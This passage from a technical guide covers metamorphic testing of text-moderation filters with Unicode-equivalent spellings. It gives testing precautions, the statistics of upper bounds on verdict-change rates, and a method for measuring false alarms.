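*MTTM* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to filters for abusive messages, spam and pornography. It derived eleven kinds of change that should not alter a filter's verdict from a study of 2,000 messages from real users. The tests exposed many errors in three commercial services of the time. Retraining one model on the test cases removed most of its errors without reducing its accuracy on the original test set.

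Their paper also explains why such tests can be hard to build. It cites an earlier finding that 44% of the test cases from leading tools were faulty because the changes had altered the meaning or broken the grammar. Canonically equivalent copies avoid this problem because they can't change a word's meaning. A filter fault found this way is also easier to repair, because the operator can add a normalisation step instead of retraining the model.

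Testers should still label each sample "harmless" or "disallowed", because a filter that gives every copy the same wrong verdict passes the metamorphic test. The labels also show whether a changed verdict means that the filter missed at least one spelling of a disallowed sample or raised a false alarm on a harmless one.

Several precautions make the results more reliable:

- Store the test strings as numeric escapes such as `\u0308`, and confirm which code points reach the filter. Otherwise a text editor or web client may compose the letters on the way, and the test will pass without testing anything.
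- Run the test once with normalisation switched off. If no verdict changes, the samples are probably too easy or the copies are not really different.
- Generate the copies with a different library from the one in the filter, so that an error in one isn't hidden by the same error in the other.
- Send identical copies twice. Some classifiers give slightly different scores on repeated runs, and the operator needs to know how often that alone changes a verdict.
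- Record scores as well as verdicts. A score that moves from 0.95 to 0.85 doesn't cross a threshold of 0.8, but it shows that the classifier received different text.

### How many samples are enough?

Suppose the operator tests 300 independent samples and finds no changed verdicts. The true rate of changes may still be above zero. If it were 1%, each sample would have a 99% chance of showing no change, and the chance that all 300 showed none would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. A rate of 1% or more would therefore produce such a clean result less than 5% of the time, which makes 1% the approximate upper bound at 95% confidence. For n samples without a change, the exact bound is

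upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Samples with no changed verdict | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

When no samples change, the upper bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of samples. If one of 300 samples changes, the bound rises to about 1.6%, but the operator should find and fix the cause before calculating anything.

The samples have to be independent. One hundred messages, each in three spellings, count as 100 samples, not 300, and so do 100 messages that someone has lightly reworded twice. English sentences without accents don't count at all, because their copies are identical. The bound applies only to the kind of text the operator sampled. A clean result in German is weak evidence about Korean, so each language needs its own 300 samples. If half of them are harmless and half disallowed, the bound for each half is about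 2%.

### Testing for false alarms

A filter could pass every test so far by blocking all messages. The operator should therefore also run a large sample of ordinary, harmless text in each supported language through the filter, with and without the clean-up steps. Any message that the filter blocks only with the clean-up steps is a new false alarm.

This test matters most for lossy steps such as mark removal, which may add many false alarms. NFC should add very few, and those will mostly be messages that contain a listed word encoded with different code points, which the filter was meant to catch. A German sample should include many sentences with "schon", and a Persian one should include words that need the zero-width non-joiner. Every sample should include text copied from Macs and PDF files. Testing one step at a time shows which step causes the false alarms.

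The sample has to be larger than for the metamorphic test, because even a low rate of false alarms affects many people. Suppose the clean-up causes six new false alarms in 3,000 ordinary messages, a rate of 0.2%. The 95% interval, using the Wilson method as Negi and Beshane do, is about 0.09% to 0.44%. A service with 100,000 harmless messages a day would wrongly block about 90 to 440 more of them each day.

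The operator should decide in advance what false-alarm rate is acceptable and keep some of the samples unseen until the rules are final. Otherwise the operator may add an exception for each false alarm until the test passes, and the result will overstate how well the filter works on new messages. Negi and Beshane fixed their rules for dividing the data before testing, and reported the loss of useful text alongside the protection gained. A report on a text filter should give both results for each language, because an average can hide a language in which the filter works badly.
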